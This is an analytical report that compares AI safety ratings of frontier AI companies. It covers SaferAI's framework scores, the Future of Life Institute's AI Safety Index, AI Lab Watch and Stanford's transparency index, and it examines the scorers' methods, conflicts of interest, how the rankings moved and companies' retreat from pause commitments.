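Overall scores range from 8% to 34%, and no company reaches 50% in any dimension. Anthropic leads narrowly because of its governance score. Without that dimension, OpenAI would average 33% and Anthropic 29%.

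Companies with similar overall scores can have very different frameworks. xAI and Amazon scored 16% and 18% overall. xAI published a five-step account of how someone might use AI to design a biological or chemical weapon, which the scorers consider the best description of a risk in any framework. But it scored 0% on protecting its models from theft, about which it wrote only that it had "implemented appropriate information security standards". Amazon filled nearly three pages with security measures, including the encryption standards it uses, and scored 74% on that subject but only 11% on identifying risks.

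These scores are no longer the latest, because SaferAI updated its ratings in July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). Some of the frameworks scored in the table have also changed. Anthropic's 34% is for version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from May 2025. In version 3, released in February 2026, Anthropic removed its commitment to pause even if competitors did not pause.

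In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi calls the new version "a plan of action, not a set of commitments", because Anthropic can change it at any time. Under SaferAI's method, this should lower Anthropic's score for its pause policy, which was 50% for version 2.2. Its scores elsewhere might rise, since it now plans to publish a report on the overall risk from its models every three to six months. Stelling and colleagues note that Anthropic explained its reasons for the change at length. They found no similarly clear justification when xAI and Google DeepMind weakened their frameworks.

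### What the frameworks lack

All twelve companies scored 0% on one criterion, a promise to let outside evaluators write up their findings independently and without suppression. Without that promise, a company could invite outsiders to test a model, as several do, and still control what the public learns from the test.

The search for unanticipated dangers is almost as weak. Nine companies scored 0% for this, and the other three scored no more than 10%. Most frameworks list two to four known dangers, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and contain no process for finding others. OpenAI's earlier framework set up a team to look for new categories of risk, so the idea is known in the industry despite the low scores.

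Companies also score poorly on safeguards against loss of control, with a median of 6%. Anthropic commits to developing an "affirmative case" that its models are safe but doesn't set out the steps for doing so. OpenAI lists properties it would want a model to have, such as being unable to carry out tasks autonomously, but doesn't say how it would measure them. The low scores may reflect the state of the science as much as the companies' effort, because nobody yet knows which methods will work.

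The gaps in governance are harder to excuse, because banks and nuclear operators have long had risk committees and internal auditors. Seven of the twelve companies, including OpenAI and Meta, scored 0% on internal audit. Only G42 has a formal committee of managers responsible for AI risk. Only Anthropic describes in detail a senior post for overseeing its framework, the Responsible Scaling Officer, and the scorers couldn't tell whether the officer makes decisions or checks those made by others.

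Companies do better at describing how they decide whether to go ahead with a model. Anthropic, OpenAI, G42, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon each scored 75% for setting out who decides and on what basis. Anthropic also scored 100% for specifying how often it will test its models, in terms of both elapsed time and added computing power.

### The peer ceiling

The peer ceiling is the score a company would get if it adopted the best practice found among the rated companies for each of SaferAI's 65 criteria. Combining the highest score on each criterion using SaferAI's usual weights gives a ceiling of 54%, three times the median.

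Stelling and colleagues use the ceiling to separate two reasons for low scores. In governance, the ceiling is 75% and the median is 20%, so good provisions exist but most companies haven't adopted them. In risk analysis and evaluation, the ceiling is only 39%. Companies may score low there because they need methods that nobody has invented yet, such as a reliable way to estimate the probability of an AI-assisted attack.

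The ceiling may not be a target that every company could meet right away. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the best score belongs to a company outside the five that SaferAI regards as leading in capability (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI). Stelling and colleagues point out that such companies may face less pressure to carry out what they write, which makes ambitious promises easier to make. A practice that suits one company may also fail at another.

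The ceiling is probably also somewhat too high. Each score involves some judgement, so some will be too high and others too low, and picking the highest of twelve scores 65 times tends to select the ones that are too high. The ceiling is still useful evidence that companies could promise more than they do, but it is weaker evidence about whether one company could keep all these promises at once.

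### Is the standard too strict?

Holding a young industry to the standards of nuclear power and aviation may seem unfair, especially when its products change every few months.

SaferAI accepts part of this. Stelling and colleagues call their criteria "an aspirational benchmark" and say that low scores are natural in such a new field. They chose a demanding standard because regulators, investors and the public may expect a framework to give them the same assurance as a risk-management policy in another dangerous industry. A standard based on what AI companies already do could not show whether the whole industry falls short. They also cite the peer ceiling in reply, since it depends only on commitments AI companies have already made.

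That reply is convincing for governance, where a company can appoint an auditor without a scientific breakthrough. It is less convincing for risk analysis, where the low ceiling suggests that the strict standard penalises companies partly for not doing what nobody can do. The study also doesn't score a nuclear operator or an airline, so readers can't tell what a well-run company in those industries would get. The scores are therefore better for comparing companies, or one company's successive frameworks, than for judging how far the AI industry is from adequate safety.

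A related complaint is that flexibility can be useful. If nobody knows which safeguards will work, a company that commits to specific measures may end up with the wrong ones, and rigid commitments could distort how it assesses risk. Stelling and colleagues answer that vague wording may suit a framework meant to help a company learn, but not one that regulators will use to hold the company to account, as they now can in California. SaferAI's scoring rules favour accountability, so a reader who thinks frameworks should mainly support learning has reason to give the scores less weight.

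### How much depends on judgement

A rating of "partially addressed" scores 25%, and "moderately addressed" scores 50%. The line between the two is not sharp, and Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that reasonable people could disagree.

To limit the problem, one researcher scored the first three dimensions and another scored governance. Two more then checked the scores for consistency across companies, and the team revised them until little disagreement remained. When a company published a new framework during the study, the team rescored that company and looked again at the others. The team considers publishing its reasoning the most important protection, because readers can check any score against the quoted text.

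These steps make the scores more consistent but don't show that another team would reach the same ones. All the scorers worked at SaferAI, and their account of the process doesn't include how often they initially disagreed. The AI Safety Index isn't a fully separate check on SaferAI's assessment of frameworks, because SaferAI gave the index's publisher, the Future of Life Institute, both the indicators and the evidence it had gathered.

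A single score can hide a lot of judgement. On the criterion for pausing development, SaferAI gave both OpenAI and xAI 50%. OpenAI commits to "halt further development" of a model that reaches its critical threshold until it has adequate safeguards. xAI wrote that it "may temporarily fully shut down" a system if the risks were "material and unjustifiable", and it got the same score despite SaferAI's rule against discretionary language. The scorers had a reason to mark OpenAI down, because it doesn't address withdrawing a model already released, but many readers would still consider its promise much stronger than xAI's.

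Disagreements like this have little effect on the gap between the top and bottom of the table. If every criterion had the same weight, raising one score from 50% to 75% would raise a company's total by about 0.4 points. OpenAI would need three such changes to erase Anthropic's one-point lead, and Cohere would need more than 60 to match Anthropic. The broad groups in the table are therefore more reliable than the exact order within them.

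### The framework SaferAI helped to write

G42, whose framework SaferAI helped to write, ranks third, ahead of Meta and Google DeepMind. Stelling and colleagues disclose SaferAI's role in footnotes. In describing the scoring process, they mention no special arrangement for G42, such as an outside scorer.

A scorer could rank G42 this highly without favouritism, because people who know what SaferAI looks for can help a company write a document that contains it. In that case, G42's rank partly reflects SaferAI's skill at meeting its own criteria. G42's advantage is concentrated in governance, where a company can score well by setting out committees, audits and reporting lines. On the average of the other three dimensions, it would fall to fifth.

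G42's 90% for external audit also looks generous beside other scores in the study. These audits verify compliance with G42's policy, but the scorers gave the company only 25% for internal audit because its auditors would check compliance rather than whether the safeguards work. Anthropic received 75% for roughly annual outside reviews, which the scorers criticised for covering only whether the company follows its procedures. G42's promise to seek expert advice may explain some of the difference, but elsewhere the scorers marked that promise down because G42 will seek advice only "as deemed appropriate".

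If the 20 governance criteria counted equally, lowering G42's external audit score to 75% would reduce its overall score by about 0.2 points, not enough to erase its three-point lead over Meta. G42 also does little to raise the peer ceiling. Leaving it out would lower the overall ceiling by about one point and the governance ceiling from 75% to about 71%, mainly because no other company has a comparable risk committee. The conflict of interest therefore has little effect on the study's findings about the industry, but G42's third place needs confirmation from scorers who had no part in writing its framework.

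## Other scorecards and why raters disagree

SaferAI ranks G42 third, but neither the AI Safety Index nor AI Lab Watch, a scorecard run by one person, covers the company, so its rank can't be checked against either. Larger companies have several ratings, which sometimes conflict. For example, SaferAI rates Meta slightly above Google DeepMind, while the other two put Google DeepMind well ahead.

### AI Lab Watch

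Zach Stein-Perlman (2024), in *Introducing AI Lab Watch*, describes his scorecard as unfunded and unaffiliated with any organisation. He lists actions that companies could take to make AI safer, then judges how fully each company has carried them out. He worries mainly that future AI systems could cause an existential catastrophe, so he looks more for preparation for extreme risks than for everyday product safety.

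He rebuilt the scorecard from scratch in May 2025, announced it in his newsletter, also called *AI Lab Watch*, and last updated it that September. It covers Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Meta, xAI, Microsoft and DeepSeek. Each company gets a percentage in every category, and readers can click a score for more detail.

Scores vary widely from one category to the next. For sharing information about incidents, risks and capabilities, Stein-Perlman (2025) gave Anthropic 35%, OpenAI 32%, xAI 28% and Google DeepMind 13%. The other three companies scored zero. The planning category covers whether a company has prepared for dangerous capabilities to appear soon and for safety to prove difficult. Google DeepMind scored 26% in it, Anthropic 14%, Microsoft 1% and the rest zero. Stelling and colleagues gave Google DeepMind 20% overall and Meta 5%.

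In *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, Stein-Perlman wrote that he didn't "feel great about the numbers" and saw the site mostly as a collection of information. One reader asked why it then had so many numbers, and another asked what a score of 100%, 50% or 37% would mean. Stein-Perlman replied that the numbers conveyed real information and were much better than nothing.

His defence is reasonable if readers use the scores to find where companies differ and then look at the reasons, but weaker if they quote an overall percentage by itself. As the only judge, he may apply the same standard to every company, but any mistaken view he holds about what makes AI safer can affect all the scores.

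### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index measures how much companies disclose about the way they build and release foundation models, the large general-purpose models that underlie many AI products. It scores each company out of 100. The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 40 in 2025.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* treats the latest 18-point drop in the average score as a reversal of earlier progress. But the researchers also changed the indicators, so the drop doesn't show how much less companies disclosed. Replacing questions that most companies already answer with harder ones would lower the average even if every company disclosed the same information as before.

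The researchers had said in *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) that they would adjust the indicators to keep up with the technology and the policy debate. They also wanted the index to show whether companies were becoming more open over time. These aims conflict because changing the indicators makes the trend hard to read. Comparing companies within one edition avoids the problem.

The 2025 edition found that companies tend to disclose the results of tests for capabilities and risks, but disclose less about their methods, the role of outsiders and whether anyone could reproduce the results. They also say little about train-test overlap, which occurs when a model has seen test questions during training. Without that information, an outsider can't tell whether a model did well because of its ability or because it had memorized the test material.

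Five members of the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body, finished in the middle of the ranking. The researchers suggest that major companies want to avoid a very low rank but have little incentive to be highly transparent. Kevin Klyman, one of the researchers, took a job at Google in October 2025, after the team had finalised the scores. He had no further role in the project.

A company can be transparent about poor practice. Z.ai, for example, admitted that it had commissioned no outside testing before release. It should gain points for that admission in a rating of transparency and lose points for the lack of testing in a rating of risk assessment. The two ratings would then differ without either being wrong.

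### Berkeley's assessment

In April 2026, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, assessed Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta against a set of high-priority practices for managing the risks of general-purpose AI. According to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026), they found that the companies followed the practices to varying degrees. The researchers called for stronger documentation and controls in areas including risk assessment and managing models after release. eWeek gives no company scores, so its account can't be used to decide between Meta and Google DeepMind.

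The practices probably come from Berkeley's *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025), a guide for developers. The Berkeley team had already tried the guide's recommendations on older models from the same four companies: GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2 and Llama 2. One recommendation was to tell regulators, users and affected communities about known risk factors, through system cards or other means.

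In that earlier trial, described in Tech Policy Press' *Can We Manage the Risks of General-Purpose AI Systems*, the team rated the fulfilment of each step as High, Medium or Low, or as Unclear if it found too little information. It used only public information and acknowledged that this limited the test.

The Unclear rating separates missing evidence from evidence of poor practice. SaferAI doesn't make this distinction, because it scores anything a framework doesn't mention at 0%. However, the Unclear rating also lets a company avoid a low rating by staying silent.

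### Scope, measurement and weight

Investors have faced a similar problem for years with ESG ratings, which score companies on their environmental, social and governance performance. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared six such ratings for 924 companies. The correlations between pairs of ratings ranged from 0.38 to 0.71 and averaged 0.54, where 1 means that two sets of scores rise and fall together perfectly and 0 means that they have no linear relationship.

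Credit ratings from different agencies have a correlation of 0.99. One reason is that credit raters all estimate roughly the same thing, the probability that a borrower will default, and they work from mature financial reports. ESG raters must first decide what good performance means, and companies have wide discretion over what they report. Raters of AI safety face much the same problems.

Berg and colleagues divide disagreement into three parts:

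- Scope is what a rater counts. One rater may include a company's lobbying while another leaves it out.
- Measurement is how a rater judges something that others also count. Labour practices might look good if a rater uses staff turnover and bad if it uses the number of court cases brought by workers.
- Weight is how much each item contributes to the final score.

To find how much each source of disagreement contributed, they sorted the raters' 709 indicators into 64 categories and calculated a score for each company in each category. They then estimated the weights that would best reproduce each rater's published ratings. From these estimates, they attributed 56% of the disagreement to measurement (different scores in shared categories), 38% to scope (categories that only one of two raters covered) and only 6% to weight (different weights for the categories).

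The division between scope and measurement depends partly on how researchers define the categories. If Berg and colleagues had counted only identical indicators as shared, they would have attributed all the disagreement to scope. They therefore repeated the analysis with a different set of categories, from an accounting standards body, and got consistent results.

They also found a rater effect, often called a halo effect, in which a company that did well in one category tended to do well in others with the same rater. This effect explained 15% of the variation in category scores. Something similar could happen in the AI Safety Index, where Anthropic leads five of the six domains. Anthropic may be better in all five, or reviewers who think well of it may grade it generously throughout. Outsiders can't test for this because the institute keeps individual grades confidential.

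The ESG percentages don't apply to AI ratings. ESG raters all try to cover a broad range of company conduct, whereas SaferAI deliberately assesses only safety frameworks, so differences in scope probably explain more of the disagreement between AI raters. Repeating the calculation for AI is impractical because SaferAI and the AI Safety Index have only five companies in common, too few to reliably estimate the weights of even a handful of categories.

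### Meta and Google DeepMind

The three parts can still help to explain a single disagreement. The table compares the two companies' scores in three ratings from late 2025.

| Rating | Meta | Google DeepMind | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| SaferAI, December 2025 | 21% | 20% | Meta ahead by 1 point |
| AI Lab Watch, last updated September 2025 | 5% | 20% | Google DeepMind ahead by 15 points |
| AI Safety Index, Winter 2025 (maximum 4.3) | 1.10 | 2.08 | Google DeepMind ahead by 0.98 |

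Different **weights** could reverse SaferAI's ranking of Meta and Google DeepMind, but they can't easily explain the size of the gaps in other scorecards. Meta leads by 1 to 6 points on three of SaferAI's four dimensions, while Google DeepMind leads by 7 points on risk treatment. Google DeepMind would move ahead if SaferAI raised the weight of risk treatment from 25% to above about 32% and kept the other three weights equal. But even if risk treatment were the only dimension, Google DeepMind would lead by 7 points, less than half its lead in AI Lab Watch.

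**Scope** explains more of the disagreement. Stelling and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to their focus on explicit commitments in frameworks, since other raters also consider safety research and system cards. For example, Stein-Perlman has a planning category, in which Google DeepMind scores 26% and Meta scores zero, but SaferAI's four dimensions include no equivalent.

The AI Safety Index scores also show that scope must matter. If the institute weighted its six domains equally in the Winter edition, as it does now, even an A+ for Google DeepMind's framework and an F for Meta's would have put the companies only 0.72 points apart overall. The actual gap was 0.98 points. At least a quarter of that gap must therefore have come from other domains, and probably much more, because reviewers are unlikely to have given the two frameworks such different grades.

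**Measurement** is harder to isolate. SaferAI gave Meta 41% for risk modelling, the highest score of any company, because Meta says it maps how a catastrophe could happen and publishes specific scenarios, such as AI carrying out an entire cyberattack on a well-protected corporate network. SaferAI marked Google DeepMind down because its wording leaves more to the company's discretion.

Another rater could read the same documents and prefer Google DeepMind's. SaferAI scores only whether a company has set thresholds, so a rater who asked whether those thresholds were low enough to catch a dangerous model in time might reach a different result. Google DeepMind is also the only company in SaferAI's study to cover all four suggested areas of danger: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and AI that speeds up AI research.

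The next table compares Stein-Perlman's scores from July 2025 with grades from the Summer 2026 edition of the AI Safety Index. The two cover similar subjects, which makes differences in measurement easier to see.

| Company | AI Lab Watch: planning | AI Safety Index: Existential Safety | AI Lab Watch: sharing risk information | AI Safety Index: Information Sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 14% | D+ | 35% | B+ |
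| OpenAI | 0% | D+ | 32% | B- |
| Google DeepMind | 26% | D | 13% | B- |

Stein-Perlman put Google DeepMind first for planning and gave OpenAI no points, while the Index's reviewers graded OpenAI slightly higher than Google DeepMind on existential safety. He also scored OpenAI far above Google DeepMind for sharing information about risks, but the reviewers gave the two companies the same grade for information sharing.

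These comparisons are imperfect because the Existential Safety domain covers research as well as plans, and the companies may have changed in the year between the two ratings. Timing can matter within a few months too. Google DeepMind published version 3.0 of its framework on September 22, 2025, so a scorecard last updated that month may not reflect it.

Stelling and colleagues argue that the different ratings complement each other because they measure different aspects of safety. This argument works when raters disagree because they cover different things, since a reader can choose the rating that covers what they care about. But when raters measure the same thing differently, as when one finds a plan adequate and another finds it empty, the reader has to examine the plan or decide whose judgement to trust.

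Requiring every rater to use the same method would reduce disagreement, but Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023) oppose this for ESG ratings. They argue that it would lock in an imperfect measure, make it easier for companies to manipulate their scores and discourage improvement. They also find that ESG ratings contain useful information despite the disagreement, especially about how ESG performance relates to stock returns. AI safety raters have no comparable outcome to check their scores against, because the catastrophes they worry about most have not happened.

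### How closely the two main ratings agree

The table ranks the five companies that both SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index rate. It uses SaferAI's December 2025 study and the two latest editions of the Index. Between those editions, the Index's reviewers moved Meta from sixth to fourth among all the companies they graded, and xAI from fourth to seventh.

| Company | SaferAI, December 2025 | Index, Winter 2025 | Index, Summer 2026 |
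|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Meta | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| Google DeepMind | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| xAI | 5 | 4 | 5 |

A rank correlation measures how similar two rankings are, from 1 for identical orders to -1 for opposite ones. The usual version, Spearman's, is based on the sum of the squared differences between each company's two ranks. For five companies, it equals 1 minus one-twentieth of that sum. SaferAI and the Winter 2025 edition differ by two places on Meta and by one each on Google DeepMind and xAI, so the squares add up to 6 and the correlation is 0.7. For SaferAI and the Summer 2026 edition, the sum is 2 and the correlation is 0.9.

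Correlations this high can arise by chance, because five companies can be arranged in only 120 orders. If one rater picked an order at random, it would have about a 12% chance of reaching 0.7 or more and a 4% chance of reaching 0.9. Small changes in scores can also change the correlations a lot. A shift of about one percentage point in SaferAI's study would have put Google DeepMind ahead of Meta and made the correlations 0.9 and 1.

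Most of the agreement comes from the two leaders, Anthropic and OpenAI. Without them, the correlation for the other three companies is -0.5 with the Winter edition and 0.5 with the Summer edition. The ratings therefore give consistent evidence that Anthropic and OpenAI rank above the other three, but little reliable evidence about how those three rank against each other.

The agreement is weaker confirmation because SaferAI supplied the Index's indicators and evidence on safety frameworks. The evidence sheets from November 2025 show the link. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) and Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025) arrange company policies under headings such as decision-making and mitigation measures, which match divisions in SaferAI's method. The sheets also use the version of Anthropic's framework that SaferAI scored.

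If SaferAI overlooked an important passage or misread a promise, the mistake could affect both its own rating and the Index's. When the Index's reviewers agree with SaferAI about a framework, this shows that other experts can draw similar conclusions from much the same evidence, but not that SaferAI chose the right evidence or asked the right questions.

This borrowing can't explain all the agreement, since frameworks make up only a sixth of the Index's overall score. But both raters also rely heavily on documents that the companies wrote, and both use work by Stein-Perlman. The Future of Life Institute started from his list of safety research, and Stelling and colleagues cite his site when they discuss xAI's thresholds. So if a company placed first in all three ratings, those results would not be fully independent.

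## How the rankings have moved since 2024

Anthropic came first in all four editions of the AI Safety Index from December 2024 to July 2026, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind always took the next two places. The order below them changed every time. Z.ai came fourth in the first edition, xAI in the next two and Meta in the latest.

The table gives each company's letter grade and score. The figures for the first three editions come from the Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index 2024*, *AI Safety Index Summer 2025* and *AI Safety Index Winter 2025*. A dash means the institute did not grade the company.

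| Company | December 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C (2.13) | C+ (2.64) | C+ (2.67) | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | D+ (1.32) | C (2.10) | C+ (2.31) | C (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind | D+ (1.55) | C- (1.76) | C (2.08) | C (2.01) |
| Meta | F (0.65) | D (1.06) | D (1.10) | D+ (1.32) |
| Z.ai | D (1.11) | F (0.62) | D (1.12) | D- (0.88) |
| Alibaba Cloud | – | – | D- (0.98) | D- (0.87) |
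| xAI | D- (0.75) | D (1.23) | D (1.17) | F (0.65) |
| DeepSeek | – | F (0.37) | D (1.02) | F (0.47) |
| Mistral | – | – | – | F (0.33) |

The six companies that the institute has graded every time averaged 1.25 in the first edition, then 1.57, 1.74 and 1.63. The average for all graded companies fell more sharply in the fourth edition, from 1.56 to 1.27, which is close to where it began. About two fifths of that fall came from adding Mistral, which had the lowest score. DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud also came last when they joined, so each newcomer has lowered the industry average without pushing another company down the ranking.

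### Changes in the Index itself

The institute has changed its indicators and its panel in every edition since the first, so a company's score can change even if its practices have not.

| | December 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence up to | November 27, 2024 | June 24, 2025 | November 8, 2025 | June 3, 2026 |
| Companies | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| Indicators | 42 | 33 | 35 | 37 |
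| Reviewers | 7 | 6 | 8 | 7 |
| Companies that answered the survey | xAI, Z.ai | OpenAI, xAI, Z.ai | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI, Z.ai | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Z.ai |

The largest redesign came between the first two editions of the Future of Life Institute's index. The institute dropped indicators on carbon offsets, data crawling, terms of service and boards of directors, among others. It also replaced its eight indicators on safety frameworks with four from SaferAI. In July 2025 it also used SaferAI's assessment of the frameworks. By July 2026 it took only the indicators and evidence from SaferAI, and its own panel did all the scoring.

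Some indicators have moved from one domain to another. The indicator on lobbying over AI regulation started in the transparency domain, moved to governance in July 2025 and went back to information sharing that December. Such moves can change an indicator's weight, because the domains count equally but contain different numbers of indicators. If reviewers weighted the indicators within each domain equally, lobbying would have made up a thirtieth of the overall score in July 2025 and a sixtieth since December.

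When the Future of Life Institute moved lobbying out of the governance domain, Anthropic's grade there fell from A- to B- and OpenAI's rose from C- to C+. Both changes fit the companies' lobbying records. In December 2025 the institute described Anthropic as relatively supportive of state AI laws and urged OpenAI to lobby less against them. Other evidence also changed between the editions, so moving lobbying may explain only part of the change in grades.

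The Future of Life Institute listed military, warfare and intelligence applications under governance in its 2024 Index, then left the subject out of both 2025 editions. In July 2026 it added an indicator on military use, which it presented as new. The Index therefore has no continuous record of how the institute judged companies' military work.

Stuart Russell, David Krueger, Tegan Maharaj and Sneha Revanur are the only reviewers who have served on every panel. Yoshua Bengio left after the first edition because of other commitments. Before the July 2026 edition, Dylan Hadfield-Menell of MIT and Jessica Newman of Berkeley left and Robert Trager joined. The Future of Life Institute calls the panel "largely unchanged".

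Even so, a change of this size in the panel could move scores more than most companies' conduct did. Suppose all eight reviewers graded every domain in December 2025, and the two who later left graded a company one full letter higher than the other six did. If Trager graded like those six, the company's overall score would fall by 0.25 with no change in its practices. That drop is larger than the latest score change for six of the eight companies in both editions. Individual grades are confidential, so outsiders can't check whether anything like this happened.

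### The first three editions

OpenAI made the largest gain between the first two editions, from 1.32 to 2.10, and overtook Google DeepMind. Most of the gain came from higher grades for sharing information (D- to B), current harms (D+ to B) and its safety framework (D- to C).

OpenAI's change in the rankings partly reflects real changes at the company. It published a new version of its framework in April 2025, and by July it was the only rated company that had published its full whistleblowing policy. But the institute had also replaced nearly all the indicators on information sharing. It dropped measures such as testimony to policymakers and Stanford's transparency scores, and added others, such as whether a company publishes a specification of how its models should behave, which OpenAI does.

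OpenAI had also declined to take part in the first survey. The Future of Life Institute lowered the transparency grade of any company that did not engage by one step. For a company that ended with a D-, that penalty lowered the score by 0.3 points in one domain and 0.05 overall. This is too small to explain why OpenAI trailed Google DeepMind by 0.23 points in 2024, or to explain much of OpenAI's later rise.

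The Chinese companies' scores have been the least stable. In December 2025 Z.ai gained 0.50 points and DeepSeek 0.65. Five months earlier, the Future of Life Institute had acknowledged that its method was "rather Western-centric" and might lower Chinese companies' scores. In the December edition, reviewers credited Chinese companies for practices that Chinese law requires, such as labelling AI-generated content and reporting incidents. Yi Zeng, who heads an AI safety institute in Beijing, had also joined the panel.

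In July 2026 Z.ai lost 0.24 points and DeepSeek lost 0.55. Neither of the earlier changes can explain these declines, because Zeng was still a reviewer and the institute still gave the panel a summary of Chinese regulation.

### From December 2025 to July 2026

The latest round is the easiest to compare with the one before it, because the institute kept all 35 indicators and added two, both in Current Harms. A single grade in the table means the grade did not change.

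| Company | Change in score | Risk Assessment | Current Harms | Safety Frameworks | Existential Safety | Governance | Information Sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | -0.01 | B to C+ | C+ to B- | C+ to B- | D to D+ | B- to B | A- to B+ |
| OpenAI | -0.03 | B to C+ | C- to C | C+ | D to D+ | C+ to C | B to B- |
| Google DeepMind | -0.07 | C+ | C | C+ to C | D | C- | C to B- |
| Meta | +0.22 | D to D+ | D+ to D- | D+ to C- | F | D to D+ | D- to D+ |
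| Z.ai | -0.24 | D+ to F | D to C- | D- | F | D to F | C- to D |
| Alibaba Cloud | -0.11 | D to F | D+ to C- | F to D- | F | D+ to D- | D+ to D |
| xAI | -0.52 | D to D- | F | D+ to D | F | D to F | C to D |
| DeepSeek | -0.55 | D to F | D+ to D- | F | F | D to F | C- to D- |

Anthropic's grade changed in all six domains, rising in four and falling in two. These changes almost cancelled out, so its overall score went from 2.67 to 2.66.

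OpenAI's score fell from 2.31 to 2.28, which lowered its grade from C+ to C because the boundary is 2.3. A single reviewer can move a score by that much, so the lower grade is very weak evidence that OpenAI became less careful.

Google DeepMind's overall score fell from 2.08 to 2.01 even though its letter grades improved on balance. Its grade fell one step for its safety framework and rose two steps for information sharing, which should have raised the overall score by about 0.07. Its scores in some other domains must have fallen without changing the letter grades, but outsiders can't tell which ones without the exact domain scores.

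### Meta and xAI change places

Between December 2025 and July 2026, Meta's score rose from 1.10 to 1.32 and xAI's fell from 1.17 to 0.65. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that Meta moved from sixth to fourth and xAI from fourth to seventh. These ranks exaggerate Meta's progress. Only 0.07 points separated fourth place from sixth in December, and every company that had been just above Meta scored below 1.10 in July, so Meta would have finished fourth even if its score had not changed.

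Meta changed some of its practices. It published a longer safety framework in April 2026, and the Future of Life Institute found that it had run more evaluations, both internally and with outsiders. Meta also answered the institute's survey, which gave reviewers details of its whistleblowing policy but didn't necessarily reflect a change in how the company works. But its grade for current harms fell two steps, and one reviewer cited a $375 million jury verdict over children's safety.

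xAI stopped answering the survey. Its largest losses came in governance and information sharing, the two domains where survey answers matter most. If xAI had kept its December grades in both domains, it would have scored about 0.98 and finished fifth, still behind Meta.

The scandal over Grok's sexualised images explains less of the fall than its prominence suggests. xAI already had an F (a score below 0.7) for current harms in December 2025, so further losses in that domain could have lowered its overall score by at most about 0.12.

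Answering the survey seems to go with better scores, but scores move just as much when participation stays the same. Four companies have started answering since the first edition, and in the edition when they did so their scores rose by 0.03 (Anthropic), 0.22 (Meta), 0.32 (Google DeepMind) and 0.78 (OpenAI). Z.ai has answered every time, and its score fell by 0.49, rose by 0.50 and then fell by 0.24. DeepSeek has never answered, and its score rose by 0.65 before falling by 0.55.

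The governance grades of xAI, Z.ai and DeepSeek all dropped from D to F in July 2026, although xAI had just stopped answering the survey, Z.ai had always answered it and DeepSeek never had. Reviewers may have become less willing to give credit where they found little evidence.

### Same document, different grade

Readers can check the consistency of the grading against two safety frameworks that the companies did not revise between editions. OpenAI last revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, before the institute stopped collecting evidence for the second edition of its ratings. The framework received a C in that edition, in July 2025, and a C+ in the next two. xAI has not updated its framework since August 2025, and the framework's grade fell from D+ to D.

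A grade can therefore move one step even when the text has not changed. The institute tells reviewers to use an absolute standard, but their expectations may rise as new laws take effect or other companies improve. The switch from SaferAI's imported assessment to the panel's own may also have affected OpenAI's grade. A one-step change in a domain is too small to show by itself that a company has improved or declined.

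Larger grade changes can also run counter to the Future of Life Institute's own findings. In December 2025 the institute called the lack of a human uplift trial in Anthropic's latest round of testing a deterioration, yet Anthropic's grade for risk assessment rose from C+ to B in that edition. Other improvements may have outweighed the missing trial, but a reader who saw only the grade would not have expected the deterioration.

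Some trends do not depend on the panel's members or their grades, because anyone can confirm them by looking for the published documents. In December 2024, three of the six rated companies had published a safety framework. By July 2026, all of the same six except Z.ai had. In July 2025, only OpenAI had published its whistleblowing policy, and a year later Anthropic had too.

### The break in SaferAI's scores

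Readers can't use SaferAI's ratings to check which movements in the Index are real, because SaferAI changed its own method over the same period. Its 2024 ratings covered system cards, research papers and other public documents, while its 2025 ratings cover only safety frameworks. The change excluded research that could have counted in favour of Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which both publish a lot of safety research, so a lower 2025 score for either company would not show that it had become less careful.

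Stanford's transparency index has a similar break in comparability, because the researchers changed its indicators in the year the average score fell. SaferAI's record is more useful for tracking changes in a single company's policy text, such as when xAI removed its promise of outside testing.

### The retreat from pause commitments

The most important change of 2026 is that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally if a model becomes too dangerous, according to the Future of Life Institute. Axios put this in its headline. The panel's grades for the four companies' frameworks do not reflect the change.

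| Company | Framework judged in July 2026 | Reviewers' criticism | Grade, December 2025 to July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy 3.2 (April 2026) and Frontier Compliance Framework (March 2026) | Replaced a pledge to pause alone with one that depends on competitors | C+ to B- |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework 2 (April 2025) | Lets the company adjust its safeguards in response to competitors | C+ to C+ |
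| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework 3.1 (April 2026) | In effect cancelled the pause commitments of earlier versions | C+ to C |
| Meta | Frontier AI Framework 1.1 (July 2025) and Advanced AI Scaling Framework 2 (April 2026) | Backslid on pause commitments | D+ to C- |

OpenAI's text was more than a year old by July 2026, so the criticism does not reflect a recent change. OpenAI still requires a halt to development at its Critical threshold, but reviewers object to a clause that lets it relax its safeguards if a competitor releases a comparable system without them. OpenAI may do this only if the overall risk of severe harm does not increase, it publicly acknowledges the adjustment, and its safeguards remain more protective than the competitor's.

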